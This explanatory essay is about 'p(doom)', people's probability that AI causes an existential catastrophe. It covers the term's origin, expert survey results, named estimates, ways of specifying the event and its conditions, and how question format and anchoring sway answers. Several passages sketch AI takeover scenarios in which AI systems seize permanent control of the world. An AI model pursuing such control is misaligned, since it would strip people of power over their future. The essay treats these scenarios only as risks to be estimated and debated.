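# When estimates of AI catastrophe matter for strategy, and how to ask for and dispute them

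## What p(doom) is and why people compare it

P(doom) is a person's probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. In mathematics, P(A) is the probability of an event A, and "doom" is a half-joking label for the catastrophe. People who work on AI safety compare their numbers in interviews, on podcasts and over dinner, and since 2023 journalists have asked company heads and officials for theirs. The answers range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Speakers also have different events and time spans in mind, so "my p(doom) is 20%" is unclear unless the speaker specifies both.

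### Credence, catastrophe and crux

A person's p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who looks at a grey sky and thinks rain as likely as dry weather has a credence of 50% in rain. A neighbour who has just seen the radar may have a credence of 90%, and neither need be reasoning badly, because they have different information. We can check a weather forecaster's credences over time by collecting all the days on which they announced 70% and seeing whether it rained on about seven in ten of them. Nobody can check p(doom) this way, because the catastrophe happens at most once and, in the worst case, would leave nobody alive to compare the estimates with the outcome.

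An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind could happen even if people survive, for instance if AI systems permanently held all the power. It resembles a life sentence served to the end, in which the prisoner goes on living but loses nearly everything he might have done. A war that killed hundreds of millions would be appalling, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

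A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the question in dispute. Say Ana puts the chance of rain at 30%, Ben puts it at 70%, and they disagree about taking an umbrella. Suppose Ben persuades Ana that the chance is 70%. If she now takes the umbrella, the chance of rain was her crux. If she still leaves it behind because she hates carrying things and doesn't mind getting wet, then agreeing about the rain hasn't settled their disagreement about the umbrella. And if the umbrella were so small that both would take it at any chance above 10%, they would agree to take it even though their estimates differ by forty points.

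### Where the term came from

The oldest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where much of the early argument over AI risk took place. Some accounts give 2010, when Tyler used the term mockingly in another comment, which readers voted down. He argued there that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warned of AI catastrophe and relied on donations, had a motive to exaggerate. He wrote that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" should not consult a "DOOM-mongering organisation".

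The next known use came about eleven years later, in late 2021, in a series of written conversations that MIRI published between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the phrase in one of them. He may have picked it up from private conversations, but it is also quite plausible that he coined it independently, since anyone who knows the notation could make up the phrase. This would be hard to establish now, so it is unclear whether today's usage descends from Tyler's, the earliest known.

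On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and that people should therefore work towards a more dignified defeat. He proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 2% to 4%. The essay made a single overall chance of survival central to the forum's arguments, though it is hard to say how much it helped popularize the phrase p(doom).

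The term p(doom) reached the wider public in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March, and over the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, began to warn publicly about the risks. By the summer reporters were asking researchers for their p(doom), and in December Kevin Roose wrote a New York Times column about the "grim new A.I. metric."

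p(doom) caught on because it makes clear how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A safety researcher asked how large the risk is may well answer "high", as a climate scientist would about climate change, and the listener has to guess whether that means 5% or 95%. Many of these researchers are also cheerful, and a visitor could discuss their work with them for an hour without learning that some of them expect AI to kill their children. Asking for a number brings out that expectation. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated AI policy with the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, which helped explain why they favored opposite policies. A listener learns much less when two people give 30% and 70%.

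### How far apart the estimates are

Most figures that journalists attribute to "AI researchers" come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts collected the latest round's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints the general version of the question from the 2023 round, in which the surveyors asked what probability respondents gave to future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and doesn't specify what governments and companies do in the meantime. The 2024 round used the same general question, according to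 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

For that round, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 people after removing those they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Pooling three versions of the question, Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The newsletter writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, which fits those shares.

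About a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or lower, and about a quarter put it at 25% or higher. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a person would need evidence about 33 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not to move from 1% to 25%.

In the 2023 round, which Grace and her colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median on the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median has since doubled to 10%, while the mean has risen by only about two points. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents choose the next round number up.

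There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. Nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. The surveyors think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it was drawn. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published. And the respondents' other forecasts aren't very consistent. They gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year when there would be an even chance that every occupation could be automated. The surveyors find it unclear why the gap is so large. Since two questions about nearly the same development produced answers 56 years apart, a single percentage for catastrophe probably depends on the wording too.

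The answer depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the question had an added remark about AI developing "unimpeded", so the result is weak evidence of what educated people in general believe.

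Chatbots' answers to this question suggest more agreement than exists among human researchers. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to be making independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, including published surveys.

### Some named estimates

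Lists of famous people's p(doom)s circulate widely. They are entertaining, and they put quite different events in one column.

In 2023, Bengio gave a 20% probability "that it turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Both wordings appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and both could include disasters from which humanity recovers. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was more careful in April of that year. He put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% on extinction. Within a week, a newspaper headline used the 50% figure and the word "doom". In September 2026, Christiano gave no number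 and spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One reader might take that to mean 3% and another 30%.

In June 2024, Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that his estimate all things considered was 10–20%. In September 2026, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

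That same month Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead, which would end about six years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates from the same autumn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Williams and Hubinger may disagree less than their percentages suggest, because Williams's figure excludes measures that might reduce the risk.

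The most extreme estimates are even further apart. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in April 2024 that the chance was below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. The two disagree under any definition of doom.

### What to do with two different numbers

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with figures like these, since outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus and here there is none. A non-expert can ask whether the difference between two estimates changes what anyone should do. A reader of his newsletter argued that the policy should be much the same at 2% as at 17%, namely to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The AI Impacts survey also gives some reason to doubt that the estimate determines the policy. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34%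 of researchers chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. Yet 51% gave the catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If the two questions went to similar groups, at least a third of those who gave 10% or more did not choose a slower pace.

How the number is asked for also matters. Someone who has never worked out a probability of extinction can still give one under pressure, and the figure may depend more on the question, or on what their friends say, than on what they believe about AI. Hinton's two answers show that even someone who has thought about it for years may need to know which of his opinions the questioner wants.

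Two people can define the event the same way and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, as superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and subject experts roughly do. They then need a way to disagree without calling each other hysterical or complacent. Forecasters and experts have tried this under controlled conditions, in a study designed to find out which beliefs about the world their estimates were based on.

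## Stating what the probability is a probability of

Paul Christiano's April 2023 estimates included four figures that a journalist could have reported as his p(doom). According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano’s doom model*, he put 11% on most humans dying because of an AI takeover, 20% on most humans dying whether or not AI takes over, 22% on an AI takeover, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future.

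The 46% has three parts. The largest is the 22% chance of a takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so about half of the takeovers he had in mind leave most people alive, at least at first. Another 9 points come from deaths without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war. The other 15 points cover futures in which most people live but humanity drives itself crazy or ends up in a dystopia it can't escape. The 20% that people often quote as his figure for extinction is his probability that *most* humans die, which would leave survivors.

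Listeners have to guess what a p(doom) means unless the speaker states which event it covers, by when, whether it assumes that someone builds advanced AI, and what it assumes governments and companies will do in the meantime. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of published estimates, uses different marker shapes for figures that differ in event, time span or conditions, and warns that the figures are not strictly comparable.

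### Which event

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. It might not cause extinction, since the AI systems might keep people alive, as we keep animals in reserves. Extinction could also happen without a takeover if people used AI to design a virus that kills everyone. And a dictator might use AI police to hold power forever. That could happen without an AI takeover or any deaths, but humanity could still lose most of the value its future might have had.

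Loss of most future value is the broadest of these events and the hardest to define, because it depends on what the speaker values. Suppose two people expect the same future, in which AI systems run everything and keep eight billion humans healthy and entertained but give them no say. If one considers this a catastrophe and the other considers it a good outcome, they could report probabilities of 90% and 5% while agreeing on what will happen.

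A reader of Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post that urges people to give up the term, made up a conversation in which two people use "doom" to mean different things. The first speaker says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the probability that humanity loses control of its future. The second thinks this is 95% likely but considers it an acceptable consequence of building AI. He takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5%. She concludes that he expects humanity to stay in control, when he is even surer than she is that it won't. They never discuss their actual disagreement, which is about whether losing control would be acceptable.

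Even the term "existential catastrophe" doesn't fully solve this problem. Another reader of King's post said he would intuitively have counted a social collapse as an existential risk, but probably not a future in which humanity never expands beyond the solar system. The usual definition could easily give the opposite result, because people might recover from the collapse, while permanent confinement to one solar system could prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise might.

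Some people deal with the ambiguity by blending their estimates for different events into one number. A commenter on a related LessWrong post had seen people give a p(doom) of 45% as a rough summary when they put extinction at 20% and takeover at 50%. A listener who thinks doom means extinction will then take the speaker's estimate of extinction to be 45%, more than double the real figure.

The probability also depends on which causes of catastrophe are counted. King notes that many people use p(doom) for dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and climate change. Even a careful question about AI risk can leave out cases that the person asking cares about. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable because AI systems did not do what the people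 deploying them intended. This leaves out a dictatorship whose AI does what the dictator intends, so a respondent who feared permanent dictatorship above everything else could honestly have given a low answer.

### By when, and whether someone builds it

King lists several things people mean by p(doom). It can be the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. It can also be the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything. King says there are about ten more definitions, and adds that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us *ever*.

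The time span alone can greatly change the probability. If someone thinks AI has a constant 0.5% chance of wiping us out in each year that we survive, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%, so their ten-year p(doom) is about 5%. Over 100 years it is 39%, over 200 years it is 63%, and with no time limit it approaches 100%. The yearly risk doesn't have to be constant for the time span to matter, since any lasting danger produces a higher probability over a longer period.

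A time span can also start from an event. Christiano's 46% covers the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, so it has no calendar date. A person who doubts that anyone will build such a system this century could accept the 46% and still not be worried.

Put in symbols, for a catastrophe that only superintelligence could cause:

P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(someone builds superintelligence by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given that someone builds it by then)

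Suppose Dora puts these two factors at 25% and 40%, and Emil puts them at 80% and 12.5%. They disagree on both factors, but both get a product of 10%. If a company unveiled a superintelligence tomorrow, Dora's estimate would rise to at least 40%, while Emil's would be about 12.5%.

This is why King thinks each meaning has its own crux. If the question is about a catastrophe in the next few years, the answer may depend largely on whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can lead to AGI. If the question assumes AGI, that dispute no longer matters, and it matters more whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence. If the question assumes superintelligence, people will mostly argue about how hard it is to align. Two people can argue about the difficulty of alignment when their estimates actually differ because one of them doesn't expect the technology before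 2080.

### Present conditions, or all things considered

Raymond Arnold, in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, suggests separating at least two numbers: the risk if we build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the risk all things considered, which includes the speaker's forecast of how people will respond. Arnold separates them because "how hard is this problem?" and "how competently will humanity deal with it?" are fairly different questions. Someone might think the problem is terribly hard but expect governments to see this in time and stop, while someone else might think it quite easy but expect the companies to botch it. Arnold worries that a number mixing the two ends up measuring the speaker's general mood.

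A published estimate can depend heavily on how much it assumes people will do to reduce the risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six. That figure allowed for the substantial efforts he expected people to make against the risks. If humanity carried on with business as usual, he thought, the risk would be about twice as high. Ord was unusually clear about the response he assumed, but he was less clear about the event when he put the risk from "unaligned AI" at about one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the question of what that term covers.

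One commenter on Arnold's post objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques. Researchers will have different methods by the time anyone can build it, and much of the question is whether those methods will be good enough. An estimate that assumes today's methods could therefore greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to mistake answers to Arnold's conditional question for forecasts of what will happen if we continue on the current path. Those two numbers are nearly the same for some people but extremely far apart for others.

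This objection seems right to me, because a forecasting question can hold laws and treaties fixed, but it makes little sense to hold science fixed too.

Arnold could better ask what the risk is if governments add no new restrictions and the companies keep competing as they do now, using whatever safety methods they have by then. Marcus Williams's reported 70% is roughly this kind of estimate, so it should not be grouped with all-things-considered forecasts.

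### Ann, Ben and the treaty

Yudkowsky's list of complaints about p(doom), which Arnold reprints, begins with "you want action-conditional doom". Action-conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that people carry out a stated policy or action.

Ann thinks there is a 10% chance of an international treaty to restrict dangerous AI. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with the treaty and 22% without it. Ben puts the risk at 20% either way, perhaps because he expects the signatories to cheat.

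| | Risk with the treaty | Risk without it | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 22% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ann's overall figure is the average of her two conditional figures, weighted by how likely she thinks the treaty is: 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 22% = 0.2% + 19.8% = 20%. Ben's overall figure is 20% however likely he thinks the treaty is, so if they compare only their overall figures, they will conclude that they agree.

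But only Ann has a reason to work for the treaty, at least as a way of reducing this risk. She thinks it would remove 20 percentage points of risk. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty from 10% to 15% would lower her p(doom) to 19%, and a signed treaty would lower it to 2%. Ben's would stay at 20% even if the treaty were signed.

Ann's 2% is the risk in worlds where the treaty exists, and those worlds may be safer for other reasons. Suppose that only careful governments would sign, and that they would have kept the risk down to 10% without any treaty. Then the treaty itself removes 8 points, from 10% to 2%, and the other 12 points of the difference come from having careful governments. Ord draws a similar distinction for climate change. People reduced the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The risk also looks smaller because scientists found evidence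 that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, but that finding did not reduce the risk itself. To judge how much her campaigning would help, Ann should estimate the difference the treaty makes with everything else the same.

Real estimates can take the same form as Ann's. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with such a deal. He thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions. The authors put the chance of something like the deal at 5–20%.

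If we take "more likely than not" to mean 55%, Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate would be 53% if the deal has a 5% chance and 47% if it has a 20% chance. Someone who heard only "about 50%" wouldn't know that he thinks one agreement could change the risk by 40 points. The calculation is rough, because losing control is not quite the same event as total catastrophe, and AI development might still slow down some other way without this deal.

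Ryan Greenblatt's estimates cover a wider range. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. Any single p(doom) he gave would average over these cases and depend heavily on how much effort he expected.

### Whether the number is fatalistic

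Some critics object to the concept itself, not only to estimates that leave out their conditions. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because what happens depends on choices that people can still make. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices didn't affect the outcome. Other critics have since made the same objection on LessWrong, arguing that a probability suits a spectator, not someone who can affect what happens. A driver approaching a red light, for example, brakes instead of estimating the chance that he'll run it.

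The charge applies to low numbers as well as high ones. Suppose a man thinks the risk of catastrophe is 40% if humanity races to superintelligence and 1% if it goes carefully. He is 95% sure that humanity will be careful, because the danger is so obvious. His p(doom) is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. When he says "3%", his listeners conclude that there is little to worry about and no need to be careful, but he thinks care is essential and his number is low because he expects humanity to take it.

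Defenders of p(doom) reply that people routinely give probabilities to things that depend on human choices. It made sense in 1940 to ask whether Britain would win the war, and in early 2020 to ask whether a new virus would overwhelm the hospitals. They also point out that hardly anyone acting alone can do much about the risk from AI. One of them estimated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and the worst things he could personally do, so he can leave his own choices out of the forecast and get practically the same answer.

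That is a good defense of p(doom) as a forecast, but it doesn't show that his choices are unimportant. Changing the chance that eight billion people die by 0.01 percentage points amounts to 800,000 lives on average. He may well overestimate his influence, but even a hundredth of that change would amount to 8,000 lives.

Critics reply that "we" includes groups and governments, whose choices change the probability a great deal. Suppose a president can bring Ann's treaty into force by signing it. Ann's 20% is no use to him, because it includes a 90% chance that the treaty fails, and he is deciding whether it fails. He needs to know the risk if he signs and the risk if he doesn't. He should also be careful about announcing forecasts. If he says that other countries will never slow down, they may reasonably infer that he doesn't intend to either, and become less willing to slow down themselves.

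Most people have less influence than the president and more than the lone forecaster. One researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous system will probably be replaced within the month, but if a thousand refuse together, the company has a serious problem. Each can be right that his own decision barely matters, and they can still be wrong to treat their combined decisions as something they can't influence. So the charge of fatalism is fair when people who could act together use an overall p(doom) to decide whether to act, but not when someone only wants to know how things are likely to go.

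### A form of words

The following question specifies the event, the date, and the assumptions about whether anyone builds advanced AI and how people respond. The parts in brackets are examples that the speakers can change.

> What is the probability that [AI systems permanently take control of the world from people] before [2040], allowing for the chance that nobody builds AI capable of it by then and for whatever you expect governments, companies and researchers to do?

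Someone who wants to leave timelines out of it can replace "allowing for the chance that nobody builds" with "assuming that somebody builds". If there is a policy in dispute, a second question should follow:

> What would that probability be if [the major powers signed and kept a treaty restricting such AI], and what would it be if they didn't, with everything else the same?

The answer can be much shorter than the question. If Ann means a takeover before 2040, and her figures reflect only the treaty's own effects, she can say, "20% for an AI takeover before 2040, all things considered; 2% with the treaty and 22% without." Ben can say, "20%, treaty or no treaty." They can then argue about whether the signatories would cheat.

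## Asking for an estimate without forcing one

Farid has never worked out a probability for an AI takeover. At a dinner, a friend asks him for one, specifying the event, the date and the conditions. Two other guests have just said 60% and 70%, and everyone is waiting. Farid says 40%, mainly because it's lower than their estimates but not so low that it seems rude. He then spends an hour defending 40% and goes home half believing it. His friend worded the question well, but the other guests' estimates and the pressure to answer shaped his number more than his views on AI did.

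### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky attacked this custom in a 2025 thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people around him to stop trading "AI timelines" at parties, meaning their guesses about when advanced AI will arrive. Just as they seemed to be listening, he said, people invented p(doom) and began trading that instead.

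One of his objections is that most people lack the skill to give such a number. They haven't had even basic training in calibration (matching one's probabilities to how often things happen) or in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A forecaster who has scored hundreds of her own predictions knows roughly how 5% differs from 15%. Someone without that practice may only feel that a catastrophe is unlikely but not absurd, which fits both figures. If pressed, they will pick one, and nobody will know how close they came to picking the other.

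The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) for a similar reason. He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. If he had said "20%", most listeners would have remembered the number without any warning attached to it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that giving a number can distort a person's own thinking. He says these intuitions are at best rough log odds, and that forcing them into that form may "do violence to your own mind". He has held a similar view since at least 2008, when he wrote that "numbers should come from numbers" and advised against using non-numerical reasoning to produce what looks like a numerical probability.

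One reader of the thread wanted a longer defense of this claim, because numbers make it easier to check estimates against each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% by 2040 and 3% by 2100 has made a mistake, since the period to 2100 includes the period to 2040. He might never have noticed it if he had said "unlikely" both times.

Another reader replied that a probability is like an average. If two people tell each other their lists of numbers both average seven, they will probably assume the lists are similar, though the lists may have no numbers in common. Before the exchange, they at least knew they knew nothing about each other's lists. The same reader leaves numbers out of his own posts because he finds that when he includes one, about half the comments are about it.

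Yudkowsky gives no evidence in the thread that stating a probability harms anyone's thinking, and the reader makes a good point about consistency. But the two replies concern different situations. A person checking his own beliefs can write down five probabilities and cross out four, whereas Farid had to say one aloud and then stand by it.

The last objection is social. Yudkowsky says people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the factual questions behind it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King half remembers a Twitter joke that people whose p(doom) was too low could now be turned away from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". Effective altruism is a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. King couldn't find the joke again, so it is hardly evidence, though his readers could understand it without an explanation.

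A LessWrong user called 1a3orn makes the complaint more seriously, saying that people will often argue you should be ignored if your number is too far above or below their own. Anyone who knows this has a reason to give an estimate closer to their listeners' own.

### What the answer is good for

Liron Shapira has an obvious interest in defending the question "What's Your P(Doom)?", a regular segment of *Doom Debates*, his YouTube show and podcast. He grants that if most people put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing about whether 30% or 70% was closer would waste a debate. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some give a figure like 0.1%, which he considers crazy, and others get stuck on whether it makes sense to assign such a probability at all. He also finds that guests' policy arguments often depend on whether they accept that range.

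Shapira says that the answer may yield only about one bit of information, but an important one. A bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is about right. If a third of guests give estimates outside the range of 10% to 90%, learning whether a particular guest does yields 0.92 bits on average. If only one guest in twenty did, the answer would yield 0.29 bits. Shapira chooses guests to debate him, so the proportion could be quite different in an office or a parliament.

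The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes how asking for someone's p(doom) can be useful in private conversation. Its author might ask someone who builds more capable AI at a leading company. If the person says 80%, the author doesn't need to persuade them that AI is dangerous, and the two can discuss what someone in that job should do about it. If the person says less than 1%, the author will sometimes explain the case for worrying. The answer also leads naturally to "why?", and the author cares much more about the person's reasons than about the number. The author considers the number much less useful between two people who already know the arguments, since they can go straight to discussing how the world might survive.

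The post treats a figure below 1% as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". This is close to the dismissal that 1a3orn complains about, and it can easily be wrong. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01% after years of public argument with people who fear it, so he has certainly heard their case. It is reasonable to respond to a low number by asking whether the person knows the arguments, but the number alone doesn't show that they don't.

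A short explanation can make an estimate much more informative. The author puts the chance of AI catastrophe at about 80%, and most of the remaining 20% comes from the chance that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Without that explanation, a listener might think the author gave alignment research a one in five chance of success.

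Asking can also reveal grim expectations that cheerful safety researchers don't volunteer. They may have shared them many times already, worry about sounding like propagandists, or find their technical work more interesting to talk about. If someone asks for their p(doom), they usually tell the truth, even if they first say they dislike the question. One of Yudkowsky's critics says it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate of it.

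These are good reasons to ask, and none of them requires a precise answer. Shapira needs to know which side of a line his guest is on, and the partial defense uses the question to find a topic for the next half hour. "Somewhere between 5% and 40%" would probably be enough for both purposes.

### How the question changes the answer

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the classic experiment. People watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people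 for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Everyone in that experiment knew the number came from a wheel. At Farid's dinner the numbers came from people he respects, so he had better reason to move towards them.

The format of the question can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 912 college graduates about human extinction by 2100. When FRI asked for percentages, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

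| | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. It's hard to believe these people had a stable opinion that both questions measured.

It's also hard to say what caused the drop, because FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages in questions like who will win an election and "1 in X" in questions like who will win the lottery, so they give larger numbers as percentages and smaller ones as odds. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and offered a small bet on it. He proposed testing the two explanations by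 showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident.

An FRI employee, speaking for himself, said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had considered views already, and among superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the reader who had blamed the format pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. Suppose asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten thousandfold, both far less than it lowered the public's. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, so the two groups would nearly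 agree and neither would sound worried.

Nobody should assume that this would happen, but someone who hears "2%" from a person new to the subject can easily check it by asking whether "1 in 50" also sounds right. If the person is startled and says "no, much less than that", the first answer mostly reflected the format.

Surveyors can measure such effects by randomly giving people different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, did this for every question about when AI would reach a milestone. Each researcher either estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone by fixed dates or said when that chance would reach fixed levels. Because the surveyors assigned the versions at random, they could attribute a large difference between the groups to the wording.

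At the Harvard event, audience members chose from bands such as 40–60%, whereas the AI researchers had typed in any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the bands as one likely reason why the audience's answers were so much higher. But the audience had also chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and the two groups answered more than two years apart. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the bands.

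### Hearing other people first

Suppose Gina says the risk is 2%. Hugo privately thinks it's 30%, but he respects Gina, so he goes halfway and says 16%. Their answers average 9%, while their original views average 16%. Gina's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight in the 9% figure because it also went into Hugo's answer. Hugo may have been sensible to move towards her, but someone who averages their answers unknowingly counts her evidence twice.

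Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this kind of influence in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students factual questions about subjects such as Swiss geography and crime, and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average or everybody's answers, while others saw neither. Among those who saw this information, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the groups' collective estimates didn't become more accurate.

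The experiment used questions with known answers, and p(doom) has no known answer, so the result may not carry over exactly. If anything, the problem is probably worse for p(doom), because nobody has observed a superintelligence, whereas a student who moves away from the right length of a border may at least half remember a map.

People also change their answers to suit a listener. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a report of a survey of people who work on AI risk, described doing this without meaning to. In two conversations with people he thought would be put off by a high probability of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, he gave lower probabilities for the next ten years than he usually would. He realized this only afterward. This is one person's recollection, but it is more worrying than lying would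 be, because he couldn't correct a bias he hadn't noticed.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shows one way to get people's own estimates and still let them learn from each other. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament recruited 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They made forecasts on 59 questions, discussed them in groups, and could then submit new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. Because FRI recorded the first forecasts before the discussion, it could compare them with the later ones.

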